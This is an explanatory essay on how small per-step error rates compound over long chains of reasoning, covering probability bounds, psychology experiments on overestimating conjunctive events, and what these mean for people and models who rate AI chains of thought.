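# Underestimating how errors compound in long chains of reasoning

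## The arithmetic of a chain of uncertain steps

A long piece of reasoning can look sound at every step and still probably contain a mistake, because small chances of error add up. This is true of mathematical proofs and of business plans in which each stage depends on the one before. Experiments since the late 1960s show that people tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen, even when they know how likely each one is.

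The problem now also arises with large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. Such a model usually writes out its reasoning before it answers, in what is called a *chain of thought* or *rationale*. It does this mainly because the answers improve, but the written reasoning also lets someone else check for faults, a use that *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examines. A *rater* is a person, or a model standing in for one, who judges a rationale to evaluate the model or to supply a signal for its training. Raters often give a single verdict on the whole rationale. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges with a background in olympiad mathematics marked each of more than 5,000 machine-written proofs as simply correct or incorrect. A rater who judges a twenty-step argument this way should know how often such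 arguments contain no errors.

### Multiplying the steps

*Step reliability* is the probability that a step is correct, given that the steps before it are correct. *Chain reliability* is the probability that every step in the chain is correct. Among 1,000 two-step chains with a step reliability of 95 percent, the first step is right in about 950. The second step is also right in 95 percent of those, or about 902. The chain reliability is therefore 0.95 × 0.95, or roughly 90 percent.

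In symbols, write S₁ for "step 1 is correct", S₂ for "step 2 is correct" and so on. The definition of conditional probability gives

P(S₁ and S₂) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁)

where the bar means "given that". Now treat "S₁ and S₂" as a single event, attach the third step in the same way, and carry on to step n:

P(all n steps correct) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × P(S₃ | S₁ and S₂) × … × P(Sₙ | all earlier steps correct)

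This is the chain rule of probability. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applies it to questions that a model can answer only by linking several facts, such as the birth date of the lead actor in a film directed by the person who wrote *Dune*. A model that gets the writer wrong will look for the wrong film. The rule handles this dependence without extra assumptions because each factor is already conditional on the earlier steps.

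If each of n steps has the same reliability p, the product is pⁿ. Engineers use the same formula for a machine that works only if all of its parts work, provided the parts fail independently. A chain of twenty steps, each 95 percent reliable, has only a 36 percent chance of containing no errors (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

"Every step is correct" is a *conjunctive event*, which happens only if all of its component events happen. "There is an error somewhere" is a *disjunctive event*, which happens if at least one of its components does. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974) gave the launch of a new product as an example of a conjunctive event and the breakdown of a nuclear reactor as an example of a disjunctive one, since the reactor malfunctions if any essential component fails. A chain of reasoning either contains an error or doesn't, so the probabilities of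 the two events sum to 1.

The table gives chain reliability for a few lengths, with the same reliability at every step.

| Step reliability | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

A chain of 100 steps at 99 percent accuracy per step is about as likely to be free of errors as a chain of 20 steps at 95 percent. If each step is correct with probability p, the chain's reliability falls to a level s when pⁿ = s, which happens after n = ln(s) / ln(p) steps, where ln is the natural logarithm. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives this formula for the length of task a model can manage. At 95 percent per step, the chance of an error-free chain halves about every 13.5 steps, falling to a quarter after 27 steps and an eighth after about 40. At 99 percent the halving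 takes 69 steps, and at 99.9 percent it takes 693. The paper's encouraging conclusion is that a gain in step accuracy that looks unimpressive on a short test can multiply the length of task a model completes.

Ord (2025) compared this halving to radioactive decay in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, a paper about models that carry out tasks by themselves. Ord measured a task's length by the time a human needs to complete it. If the risk of failure per minute of that time is constant, an agent's half-life is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and it succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks about a third as long. The calculation is still correct, but according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ord has dropped the hypothesis of constant risk and now thinks that the risk probably declines as a task goes on.

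For a 90 percent chance that all twenty steps are right, each step needs a reliability of 0.9^(1/20), or about 99.5 percent. Going from 95 to 99.5 percent is a gain of only 4.5 percentage points, but it means removing about nine errors in ten. For a hundred steps, the required reliability rises to 99.9 percent.

A quicker method is to add up the steps' chances of error and subtract the total from 1. Wan and colleagues use this as an approximation, and it is very accurate for short, reliable chains. For five steps at 99 percent, subtraction gives 95 percent and multiplication gives 95.1. For twenty steps at 95 percent, the approximation is useless, because subtraction gives 1 − 20 × 0.05 = 0 while multiplication gives 36 percent. The subtraction result is still the lowest possible chance that every step is correct if the errors are not independent.

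### Chains whose errors are not independent

People seldom know the step reliabilities defined above. More often they have an overall rate, such as "95 percent of the steps at each position are correct", which includes steps in chains that have already gone wrong. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides figures of this kind. Mathematically trained annotators graded 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems and found 58 percent of the steps correct. They marked a step as wrong if it built on an earlier mistake, so one early mistake could make the rest of a solution count as wrong. If each step independently had a 58 percent chance of being correct, a solution of nine steps, about the average length, would have less than a 1 percent chance of being entirely right. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the longest solutions and had the lowest share of correct steps, though still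 over half. It got 4 of its 72 solutions entirely right, or 5.6 percent, which is several times the rate this calculation gives.

Overall rates multiply only if the steps are independent, meaning that an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely. Real model errors are not like that (nor is every error fatal to the answer). Without independence, overall rates no longer fix the chance of a clean chain, but they do confine it to a range. Write pᵢ for the overall chance that step i is correct and eᵢ = 1 − pᵢ for its chance of error. Then

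max(0, 1 − (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)) ≤ P(all n steps correct) ≤ the smallest pᵢ

These limits are known as the Fréchet inequalities, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, though they are implicit in George Boole's work of 1854. The upper limit holds because a chain with no errors has no error at its weakest step. The lower limit holds because the share of faulty chains cannot exceed e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ. Every faulty chain has an error in at least one step, so the sum counts it at least once. The sum may be larger than the share of faulty chains because it counts a chain with three errors three times.

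*The Logic of Uncertainty* (Edgington, 1995) gives a physical model of how two probabilities combine. Two broken matches, of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, lie lengthwise in a matchbox of length 1. The matches represent two statements with those probabilities, and the length along which they lie side by side represents the probability that both are true. Wherever the matches are placed in the box, this overlap is at least 0.7 and at most 0.8. If the statements are independent, it is 0.72.

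If each of twenty steps has a 95 percent chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct can be anywhere from 0 to 95 percent. This range is nearly uninformative, but the twenty probabilities alone can't narrow it, because both ends are possible. Suppose each step's correctness depends on the same roll of a twenty-sided die, and each step fails on one number. If every step has a different failing number, exactly one step fails on every roll, so the chance that all are correct is 0. If they all share the same failing number, that chance is 95 percent.

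Suppose one roll of a twenty-sided die, made before the chain begins, determines the outcome of all twenty steps. If it lands on 1, the model misreads the question and every step is wrong. On any other number, every step is right. Each step is correct in 19 cases out of 20, or 95 percent, and so is the whole chain, because the steps are all correct in the same 19 cases.

If the number on the die instead determines which one step goes wrong, step 7 fails only when the die lands on 7. Each step is still right 95 percent of the time, but every roll makes exactly one step fail, so chain reliability is 0.

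The same constructions work for unequal error chances. Each step is assigned a stretch of a line of length 1, as long as the step's error chance, and fails if a single random point on the line lands in that stretch. If all the stretches start from the same end, the shorter ones lie inside the longest, so the chain is clean exactly when its weakest step is correct. If they lie end to end, the chain is clean with probability 1 minus their total length. If that total exceeds 1, the stretches can wrap around to the start of the line and cover all of it, so at least one step always fails.

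In both versions of the die, twenty steps with a 5 percent error rate produce one error per chain on average, whether or not the steps are independent. Dependence between steps changes how those errors are distributed across chains. At one extreme, one chain in twenty has an error at every step and the rest have none. At the other, every chain has exactly one error. Independent steps fall between these extremes, with no error in 36 percent of chains, exactly one in 38 percent, and two or more in 26 percent.

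Both versions are consistent with the chain rule, which multiplies each step's reliability given that all earlier steps were right, not its overall rate. With the shared misreading, the first step is 95 percent reliable and every later step is 100 percent reliable if the earlier ones were right, so the product is 95 percent. With exactly one error per chain, the first step again has a 19 in 20 chance of being right. If it is right, the error must be among the remaining nineteen steps, so the second step has an 18 in 19 chance, the third 17 in 18, and so on. If the first nineteen steps are all right, the last must be wrong, so the product is 0.

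The range is much narrower when the steps' chances of error add up to a small number. If each of twenty steps has a 99 percent chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is between 80 and 99 percent, however the errors depend on one another.

### Adams's rule for valid arguments

Logicians also state the lower limit in terms of *uncertainty*, which is 1 minus a statement's probability. In a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. If two premises are each 99 percent probable, for example, the conclusion is at least 98 percent probable. The rule follows from the lower limit above because the conclusion of a valid argument is true whenever all the premises are, and so is at least as probable as all the premises being true together. The rule is usually associated with the philosopher Ernest Adams, whom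 Edgington credits with first recognising its importance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), Suppes established the theorem in 1966.

Long arguments lose this protection. In their 1975 paper *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, Adams and Levine stated a partial converse: if an argument needs every one of its premises, the conclusion's uncertainty can equal the sum of the premises' uncertainties, or the conclusion can have probability zero if that sum is greater than 1. If each premise has an uncertainty of ε, the guarantee is gone by the time there are 1/ε premises, which is twenty premises at 5 percent. The standard illustration is a lottery with a million tickets and one winner. "Ticket 1 will lose" is nearly certain, and so is the same statement about each other ticket, but exactly one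 of these statements is false, so the conclusion that no ticket will win is certainly false.

Adams's rule applies to valid arguments, in which only the premises are uncertain. A chain of thought can also go wrong when a step does not follow from what came before. The rule still applies if one counts "this step follows" as an extra premise for each step, but then more premises have to be true.

Some conclusions do not need all their premises to be true. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey in which 629 of 1,000 people report being Democrats. A single wrong report can make "exactly 629 of them are Democrats" false, but "at least 600 are" would still be true if 29 of the 629 reports were false. Adams and Levine call this redundancy and think some of it is typical of real reasoning from many premises. This is one reason a chain can contain an error and still reach the right conclusion.

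### Clean chains, right answers and accepted chains

Chain reliability is easy to confuse with the probability that the final answer is correct and with the probability that a rater accepts the chain. Yeadon and colleagues measured all three on 237 step-by-step solutions that three frontier models wrote for hard physics questions. They recorded whether each final answer was right and, separately, where the first false step came. In 130 solutions the answer was right and there was no error. In another 24 the answer was right despite a false step, and in the remaining 83 the answer was wrong. So 65 percent of the answers were correct, but only 55 percent of the chains had no errors.

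One of those 24 solutions answered a question about whether a mute on a violin's bridge makes a certain resonance frequency go up or down. The model answered "down", but its argument was that the amplitude goes down, which is a different quantity. The answer was right by luck, because the added mass does lower the frequency. Only two of the 24 solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. In most, the false statement was part of a line of reasoning that the model later dropped or corrected, a side remark, or a slip that could not change the result.

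The gap between the two rates depends on the task. In the physics solutions, 24 of the 107 chains with an error, or 22 percent, still reached the right answer. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning from a supplied text, 49.5 percent of the chains with at least one step unfaithful to that text did so. Dekoninck and colleagues found that the gap also varies by model. When they required a correct proof and not just a correct final answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 8 percent and OpenAI's o3's score fell by almost 30 percent.

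Whether a chain of reasoning is accepted depends on the rater as well as on the chain. Yeadon's team gave their solutions to eight models acting as raters, without showing them the right answers. DeepSeek V4 Flash accepted 5.5 percent of the solutions as free of error, and Kimi K3 accepted 77 percent. Fable 5, the best of the eight at telling sound reasoning from faulty, accepted 65 percent. That happens to equal the share of correct answers, but Fable 5 accepted more than a quarter of the solutions that contained an error.

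Human experts also make mistakes. In the Open Proof Corpus, two judges independently graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4 percent of them. Most of the disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. The judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each is wrong with probability q, independently of the other, then (1 − q)² + q² = 0.904, and q is about 5 percent. But some errors are probably hard for everyone to see, and judges who miss the same error agree, so 5 percent is probably too low.

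## Experiments on judging whether several things will all happen

Someone who knows how reliable each step of a chain is can still misjudge the chain in two ways. *Conjunctive overestimation* is giving a conjunctive event, in which several things all happen, a higher probability than its components imply. The *conjunction fallacy* is judging a conjunctive event more probable than one of its components, which it can never be.

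Suppose a rater knows that each of twenty steps is 95 percent reliable and guesses that the whole chain has a 90 percent chance of containing no errors. The true chance is 36 percent, so the guess is 54 percentage points too high. It is still not a conjunction fallacy, because 90 percent is lower than the 95 percent chance that any single step is correct.

Anyone who commits the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a chain more likely to succeed than one of its steps, overestimates the chain. But people can also greatly overestimate a long chain without committing the fallacy. If each step is 95 percent reliable, a two-step chain is about 90 percent reliable, so an estimate can be only about 5 points too high before it exceeds the chance of a single step. A twenty-step chain is about 36 percent reliable, so an estimate can be about 59 points too high before it reaches that point.

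### The conjunction fallacy

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a fictional woman, Linda, to 142 undergraduates. Linda is 31, single and outspoken. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students judged whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the feminist bank teller. That option cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

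The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist", since the other option mentioned feminism, and their answer would then be reasonable. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out by changing the question. When another group rated each statement on a nine-point scale, 82 percent still gave the feminist bank teller the higher rating. The figure fell to 57 percent when the plain option became "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and was 56 percent when students said which statement they would bet on to win $10. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 percent made the error on the rating scale. Misreading may explain part of the original 85 percent, but more than a third of people still made the mistake in every one of these versions.

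Most of the students without statistical training did not try to defend their answers afterwards. One agreed that the rule was valid and explained, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

People also make this error when real money is at stake. In another experiment, students were given a die with four green faces and two red ones, and picked a sequence of colours that would win them $25 if it turned up somewhere in 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green in front, which looks more typical of a mostly green die. The longer sequence can't turn up unless the shorter one does, but 65 percent of the students who played for real money chose the longer one.

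People also made this error in subjects they knew well. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 hospital doctors short case descriptions and lists of symptoms to rank by probability. One patient had a blood clot in the lungs, which often causes shortness of breath but very rarely partial paralysis. Doctors tended to rank "shortness of breath and partial paralysis" above "partial paralysis". Over five such problems, an average of 91 percent made this error when both options were on the list. Nearly all the doctors who answered a follow-up question said they had understood that the patient might have other symptoms too, so they had not read "partial paralysis" as "partial paralysis alone".

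The forecasting experiments are closer to chains of reasoning, because one event leads to another. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and over three times as high, 0.47 percent, for the invasion and the suspension together. The invasion gave the suspension a cause and so made it easier to imagine, even though it was one more thing that had to happen. No forecaster saw both versions, so the inconsistency was between the two groups' estimates and not within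 any one person's answers.

People make the error less often when the events are unrelated. Students were asked about a Mr F., who had been selected at random by a health survey. Of these students, 58 percent thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the question paired Mr F.'s heart attack with the age of an unrelated Mr G., 29 percent made the error.

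A rationale has links of this kind throughout, since each step should be a reason for a later one. An extra reason can rightly make a reader more confident of the conclusion. But it is also one more statement that might be false, so adding it cannot raise the probability that everything in the rationale is correct. Similarly, Tversky and Kahneman noted that a lawyer who fills in an unknown motive makes the case more coherent but less probable.

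These results depend heavily on a coherent story. When Tversky and Kahneman left out the description and called Linda only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the rule. Experiments with marbles and spinners test whether people overestimate conjunctions even without a story to mislead them.

### Choosing between bets

Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, describes an early experiment of this kind, published by the psychologist Paul Slovic in 1969. One gamble paid out if a single event with probability p occurred. Another paid out only if four events all occurred, each with probability p^(1/4). If p is 50 percent, each of the four events has a chance of about 84 percent. The two gambles are equally good because the four probabilities multiply to p, but people were much more willing to play the one that needed four events.

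Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, also had people choose between simple and compound gambles. Tversky and Kahneman later used three of these gambles to illustrate how people's preferences can run in the reverse order of the odds. Most people preferred betting on seven red marbles in a row, drawn with replacement from a bag that is 90 percent red (a 48 percent chance, since 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48), to betting on one red marble from a bag that is half red (a 50 percent chance). People also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that is 10 percent red (a 52 percent chance).

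If a red marble from the 10 percent bag stands for an error, betting on at least one red marble is the same as betting that a chain of seven steps, each 90 percent reliable, contains an error. Such a chain is slightly more likely than not to contain one, but people would rather bet on an event with a 50 percent chance.

The true odds in these three bets differ by only 2 points from one to the next, so the choices show the direction of the bias but little about its size. A choice between gambles also may not reflect a judgment of probability. *Needing everything (or just one thing) to go right* (Wang, Baum and Critcher, 2023) asked people to imagine raising money for a business from several investors, all of whom had to agree. They could ask a few investors for large sums or many investors for small ones, and the researchers told them that the overall chance of success was the same. Even people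 who understood this leaned towards asking many investors.

In another of their studies, every project had a 50 percent chance of success, but the number of subtasks that had to succeed varied from two (at about 71 percent each) to six (at about 89 percent each). People offered to invest more when there were more subtasks, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's own estimate of the chance of success. When the researchers presented a project as a single risk, using the probability that the same person had earlier given for the matching series of subtasks, the preference was weaker and no longer statistically significant. Wang and colleagues think that people imagine how confident they would feel at each stage and neglect the number of stages.

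Slovic's and Bar-Hillel's subjects may therefore have liked a series of good chances partly for its own sake. Asking people for a numerical estimate avoids this problem.

### Estimating the probability directly

Cohen, Chesnick and Haran (1971), in *Evaluation of Compound Probabilities in Sequential Choice*, studied situations in which a person has to choose correctly at several stages, as when a traveller picks a means of transport for each part of a journey. According to Fischhoff, their subjects estimated a 30 percent chance that three events, each with a 50 percent chance, would all happen. The correct figure is 12.5 percent. Cohen and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which many people seemed to add the chances at the different stages instead of multiplying them. Addition alone can't explain the 30 percent estimate, since three chances of 50 percent add up to 150 percent.

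Fischhoff's own experiment is the most detailed of this group. The 210 subjects, most of them probably students at the University of Oregon, considered twelve sets of three events. Most subjects saw the events as spinners, discs with a black sector and an arrow, and estimated the chance that all three arrows in a set would stop in the black. The true chance was 0.2, 1.6 or 12.5 percent, with four sets for each. The three black sectors were the same size in some sets and very different sizes in others. The instructions explained how to write small probabilities, such as 0.006 for 6 chances in 1,000.

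Different subjects worked on different versions of the task. The basic version only showed the spinners. The second offered an imaginary $100 prize if all three arrows landed in the black. The third offered the same prize, but the spinners turned one after another and the game ended at the first miss. The fourth gave the probability of each event as a number instead of showing spinners.

The chance that all three arrows land in the black can't be higher than the chance that the least likely one does. Only 22.3 percent of subjects respected this limit in all twelve sets, even though Fischhoff counted a spinner estimate as a violation only if it was more than 2 percentage points above the limit, to allow for people misjudging the size of a sector. Writing the probabilities as numbers did not solve the problem. Of the 36 people who saw numbers, 6 never violated the limit and 11 violated it every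 time.

The table compares the average estimates for three equally likely events with those that Fischhoff quotes from the earlier studies.

| Chance of each event | True chance of all three | Cohen and colleagues | Bar-Hillel | Fischhoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 30% | – | 34% |
| 25% | 1.6% | 11% | 15% | 13% |
| 12.5% | 0.2% | – | – | 8% |

All the averages are far too high, but none is higher than the chance of a single event, so the averages alone show no conjunction fallacy.

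The averages combine two different groups. Fischhoff called subjects *coherent* if they broke the rule in no more than two of the twelve sets, and *noncoherent* if they broke it in ten or more. About 45 percent were coherent and 27 percent noncoherent. For three spinners that were each half black, coherent subjects gave an average of 20 percent. Noncoherent subjects gave 53 percent, which is about the chance for one spinner alone.

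Coherent subjects were close to the truth for the more likely conjunctions, giving an average of 14.9 percent over the four sets with a true chance of 12.5 percent. They did worse on the less likely ones, giving 3.9 percent when the truth was 1.6 percent and 1.5 percent when it was 0.2 percent. Fischhoff puts their error on the rarest events at a factor of at least five. So a person who understands that a conjunction is less likely than its parts may do quite well with three events and a moderate overall chance, but the error becomes large, as a ratio, when the overall chance is very small.

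Coherent subjects who saw spinners also gave too much weight to the least likely one. Their estimates were about twice as high when the three spinners had equal probabilities as when the probabilities were very unequal, even though the chance of all three events happening was the same. A rater with the same tendency would be suspicious of a chain with one shaky step but too confident in a chain of twenty steps that are each 95 percent likely to be right, because no step is conspicuously weak. The tendency may not be general, however, since coherent subjects who saw numbers instead of spinners hardly showed it.

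People's trouble with small numbers explains only a little of the error. Fischhoff also showed subjects individual spinners, and their estimates were close to the measured sizes. The average estimate was between 0.7 and 1.0 percent for a single spinner that was 0.2 percent black, but almost 8 percent for three spinners with the same 0.2 percent chance of all landing in the black.

In a separate task without numerical answers, Fischhoff gave people three blank discs and asked them to colour a black sector on each so that a player would have a 25 percent chance of landing on black on all three. Each sector would have to cover about 63 percent of its disc. On average people coloured 37 to 39 percent, which gives a chance of winning below 6 percent. When Fischhoff asked for lotteries with a lower chance of winning, the resulting chances were off by a larger factor.

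In the main task, the imaginary prize, the use of numbers, and spinning the discs one at a time did not consistently change the estimates. Spinning the discs one at a time should have made it obvious that each success only allowed the next trial to go ahead, and it is the version most like reading an argument step by step. Among people who saw lotteries, those who gave higher estimates also tended to offer more money to play, which suggests that their estimates were sincere.

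Fischhoff concluded that it is a bad idea to explain a small probability by breaking it into several larger ones. For a rater, "this chain has a 36 percent chance of containing no errors" is likely to be clearer than "each of the twenty steps is 95 percent reliable", even though the rater could calculate the first from the second.

### Ten or more components

Most of these experiments use few components. The Linda problem and the forecasts have two, the estimates in the table have three, and Slovic's gamble has four. Wang and colleagues used up to six, and the Bar-Hillel bets have seven. In *The Conjunction Effect*, people judged conjunctions of two and of three statements. They correctly judged the three-part conjunctions less likely than the two-part ones, though they still committed the conjunction fallacy with both. So people do lower their estimates as more things have to happen, but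 we can't tell from an experiment with three components whether they would lower them enough for twenty.

After judging twelve spinners individually, Fischhoff's subjects estimated the chance that at least one would land in the black if all twelve were spun. Their average answer was 67 percent, but their estimates for the separate spinners implied 99.6 percent. They expected about four of the twelve to land in the black, which was roughly consistent with their separate estimates, but they did not realize that this made at least one almost certain to do so.

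The answer of 67 percent is even lower than the chance for the largest spinner alone, which was 84 percent black. This is the conjunction fallacy in reverse, because at least one success can't be less likely than one particular success. Fischhoff points out that the answer also overestimates a conjunction of twelve failures. It implies a 33 percent chance that all twelve spinners miss, but by people's own estimates that chance was 0.4 percent.

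Subjects also estimated the chance of at least one success among the twelve sets of three spinners. Their average answers were between 35 and 54 percent, depending on the version. These were near the true chance of 45.5 percent because two errors cancelled out. Subjects greatly overestimated each set's chance of success, and those estimates implied a 72 to 84 percent chance that at least one set would succeed. They then underestimated how much having twelve sets raises the chance of at least one success.

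Yousif and Keil (2020), in *Illusory causal connections and their effect on subjective probability*, used many more components, up to 300. They described a jar of 20 marbles, one of them red, and asked 100 people to estimate the chance of drawing the red marble at least once in 20 draws, with each marble returned to the jar. Other groups considered 100 draws from a jar of 100 marbles and 300 draws from a jar of 300, again with one red marble. The correct answer is 63 or 64 percent in every case, but the average estimates were 42, 38 and 38 percent.

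These estimates hardly changed even though the chance of success on a single draw fell from 5 percent to a third of 1 percent, so people must have taken some account of the number of draws. But Yousif and Keil had nudged them to do so. In a pilot, many people had answered either 100 percent or the chance of a single draw, so the researchers added a hint that both answers were wrong. Without the hint, the estimates might have been quite different.

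Another group of 100 people assigned probabilities totaling 100 percent to three outcomes of the 20 draws: no red marble, exactly one, and two or more. The correct figures are 36, 38 and 26 percent, the same as in the earlier example of twenty independent steps that are each 95 percent reliable, with a red marble standing for an error. People gave 61.5 percent to no red marble, 23 percent to exactly one and 15 percent to two or more. They overestimated the chance of drawing no red marble by about 26 points.

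Of these experiments, this one is probably the closest to the twenty-step chain. The error is large, but it is only about half the 54-point error of the imaginary rater who answered 90 percent. The average person knew that twenty draws at 95 percent are much riskier than one.

Describing the same odds differently reversed the result. Yousif and Keil asked people to imagine pressing a button 100 times when it gives a prize once in 100 presses on average. People put the chance of no prize at 25 percent, when it is 37 percent. When other groups estimated the chance of at least one prize, their averages did not differ significantly from the correct answer. Choices between bets also changed. In the marble version, 217 of 300 people preferred a single draw to the 20 draws, whether the single draw had a 60, 65 or 70 percent chance of winning. In the button version, 71 of 100 preferred 100 presses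 to a single press with a 65 percent chance, although the 100 presses were slightly less likely to win.

Yousif and Keil suggest that people think the button must eventually give a prize, while putting a marble back reminds them that earlier draws don't affect the next one. Whatever the explanation, people don't always underestimate how small chances build up. It is hard to say whether a long rationale is more like the button or the marbles. A rater who thinks "there must be a mistake in here somewhere by now" is reasoning like the people with the button, and might be too pessimistic.

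The marble and button experiments also differ from a rationale because their components are all the same. Someone judging twenty draws has to consider only one probability and the number of repetitions. A rationale might contain an assumption, a quotation, four lines of algebra and a conclusion, and its reader has to judge each of these before combining the judgments. Fischhoff's spinners did vary within a set, but the highest chance on any of them was 84 percent, so they were all less reliable than the steps of a good rationale.

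### Real events and uncertain premises

People also overestimate the chance that several things will all happen when the events are more realistic than spins and marble draws. Fischhoff gave 115 people a description of a landfill containing hazardous waste. For someone to fall ill, the chemicals had to leak, the person had to come into contact with them, and the contact had to cause an illness. Spinners showed the chance of each stage. For the three levels of risk, the average estimates were 8, 14 and 30 percent, while the correct answers were 0.2, 1.6 and 12.5 percent. The results were almost the same as with plain spinners, and it made no difference whether the person at risk was the participant or somebody else.

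In a further task, 43 of these people made up their own events to fit given probabilities, such as an international event with a 75 percent chance of happening or a personal one with a 10 percent chance. Fischhoff asked for unrelated events and then had people judge how likely combinations of three were. In 42 percent of these judgments, people rated the combination as more likely than its least likely member. Those who broke the rule often with the landfill tended to do so here too, with a correlation of 0.58. Some people are evidently much more prone to the error than others, which matters when a few raters supply a large share of the grades.

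*The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* (Beyth-Marom, 1981) compared repeated events with one-off events, and events that cause each other with events that don't. People seemed to use different strategies for different kinds of event, but every strategy led them to overestimate the chance that all the events would happen. In the marble experiments in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013), more practice with the individual events helped people rank the chances more accurately but didn't reduce their overestimates.

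An argument differs from all of these because its parts are supposed to support a conclusion. For a long time, psychologists of reasoning said little about uncertainty in arguments. Over and Evans (2024) explain in *Human Reasoning* that the traditional experiments concentrated on what people infer from arbitrary assumptions, and judged those inferences only by classical logic. Experiments that require people to treat the premises as true can't show how they handle doubts about them.

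In *Uncertain deduction and conditional reasoning*, Evans, Thompson and Over (2015) asked people for the probabilities of both the premises and the conclusions of arguments containing "if". Take the argument "If it rains, the match will be off; it will rain; so the match will be off." Suppose someone thinks there is a 90 percent chance of rain, and a 90 percent chance that the match will be off if it rains. By Adams's rule, they should be at least 80 percent confident of the conclusion, because the uncertainties of the premises, 10 percent each, add up to 20 percent.

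Probability theory sets slightly narrower limits here. The chance that it rains and the match is off is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. It stays dry in 10 percent of cases, and the match might be off for some other reason in all or none of those. The conclusion's probability must therefore be between 81 and 91 percent.

Evans and colleagues found that people's answers satisfied Adams's rule, and were consistent with probability theory, more often than expected by chance. People did much better when the premises and conclusion appeared together as one inference than when they judged the statements in separate tasks. So people do take some account of the premises' probabilities, and seeing the whole argument helps them do so. These results are more favourable than those from the spinners.

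It does not show that people would judge a long argument well, though. In an argument of this kind with two premises, there is little room for a large error that is still consistent with probability theory, but the room grows as premises are added. For example, an argument might start from A₁ and continue "if A₁ then A₂", "if A₂ then A₃" and so on, up to A₂₀. Someone who gives 95 percent to A₁ and to each "if" statement can consistently give A₂₀ any probability between about 36 and 98 percent. At the upper end, A₂₀ is very likely to be true even if the argument for it fails.

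A person could therefore be 95 percent confident of the conclusion and satisfy both measures that Evans and colleagues used. That confidence might also be justified, for instance by independent evidence for A₂₀. Confidence in a conclusion is thus a poor guide to what someone thinks about the chain that leads to it. An experiment on how people judge the reliability of long arguments would have to ask them directly for the probability that every step is correct.

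## Why the estimates come out too high

Tversky and Kahneman first explained the Linda result by resemblance, because the description of Linda fits a feminist bank teller better than it fits a bank teller. But people also overestimate conjunctions of events involving marbles and spinners, where there is no such resemblance. The error doesn't require resemblance even in problems about people. *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2016) describes experiments by Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen that combined statements about two different people, for example that Linda is an active feminist and that Bill plays jazz. Nobody can resemble that combination, but people committed the conjunction fallacy as often as when both statements were about Linda. They also committed it as often in questions about the eyes and hair of aliens on imaginary planets. How often they committed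 it depended on how probable the two components were.

More recent explanations therefore concern how people turn several probabilities into one.

### Anchoring on a single stage

*Anchoring* means starting an estimate from an available number and adjusting it too little. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated it with a plainly irrelevant number, which they got by spinning a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then asked for the percentage itself. The median answer was 25 percent when the wheel landed on 10 and 45 percent when it landed on 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

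People can also anchor on their own unfinished arithmetic. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product written on the blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, while the correct answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated. The product of the first four numbers is 1,680 in the descending order and 24 in the ascending order.

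When people estimate the chance of succeeding at every stage, they naturally start from the chance of succeeding at one. The true answer is lower, so if they adjust too little, their estimate is too high. The same habit makes them underestimate the chance of at least one success, which is higher than the single-stage chance. Anchoring thus explains both errors in Bar-Hillel's bets.

Keeping estimates too close to the odds for a single stage can also cause errors that look like pessimism. In *Probability Judgements in Multi-Stage Problems*, Gneezy studied random walks with an upward drift, in which success becomes more likely over many stages. People who knew the odds for each stage gave long-run estimates close to those odds, and so underestimated the chance of success. General optimism would have led them to overestimate it.

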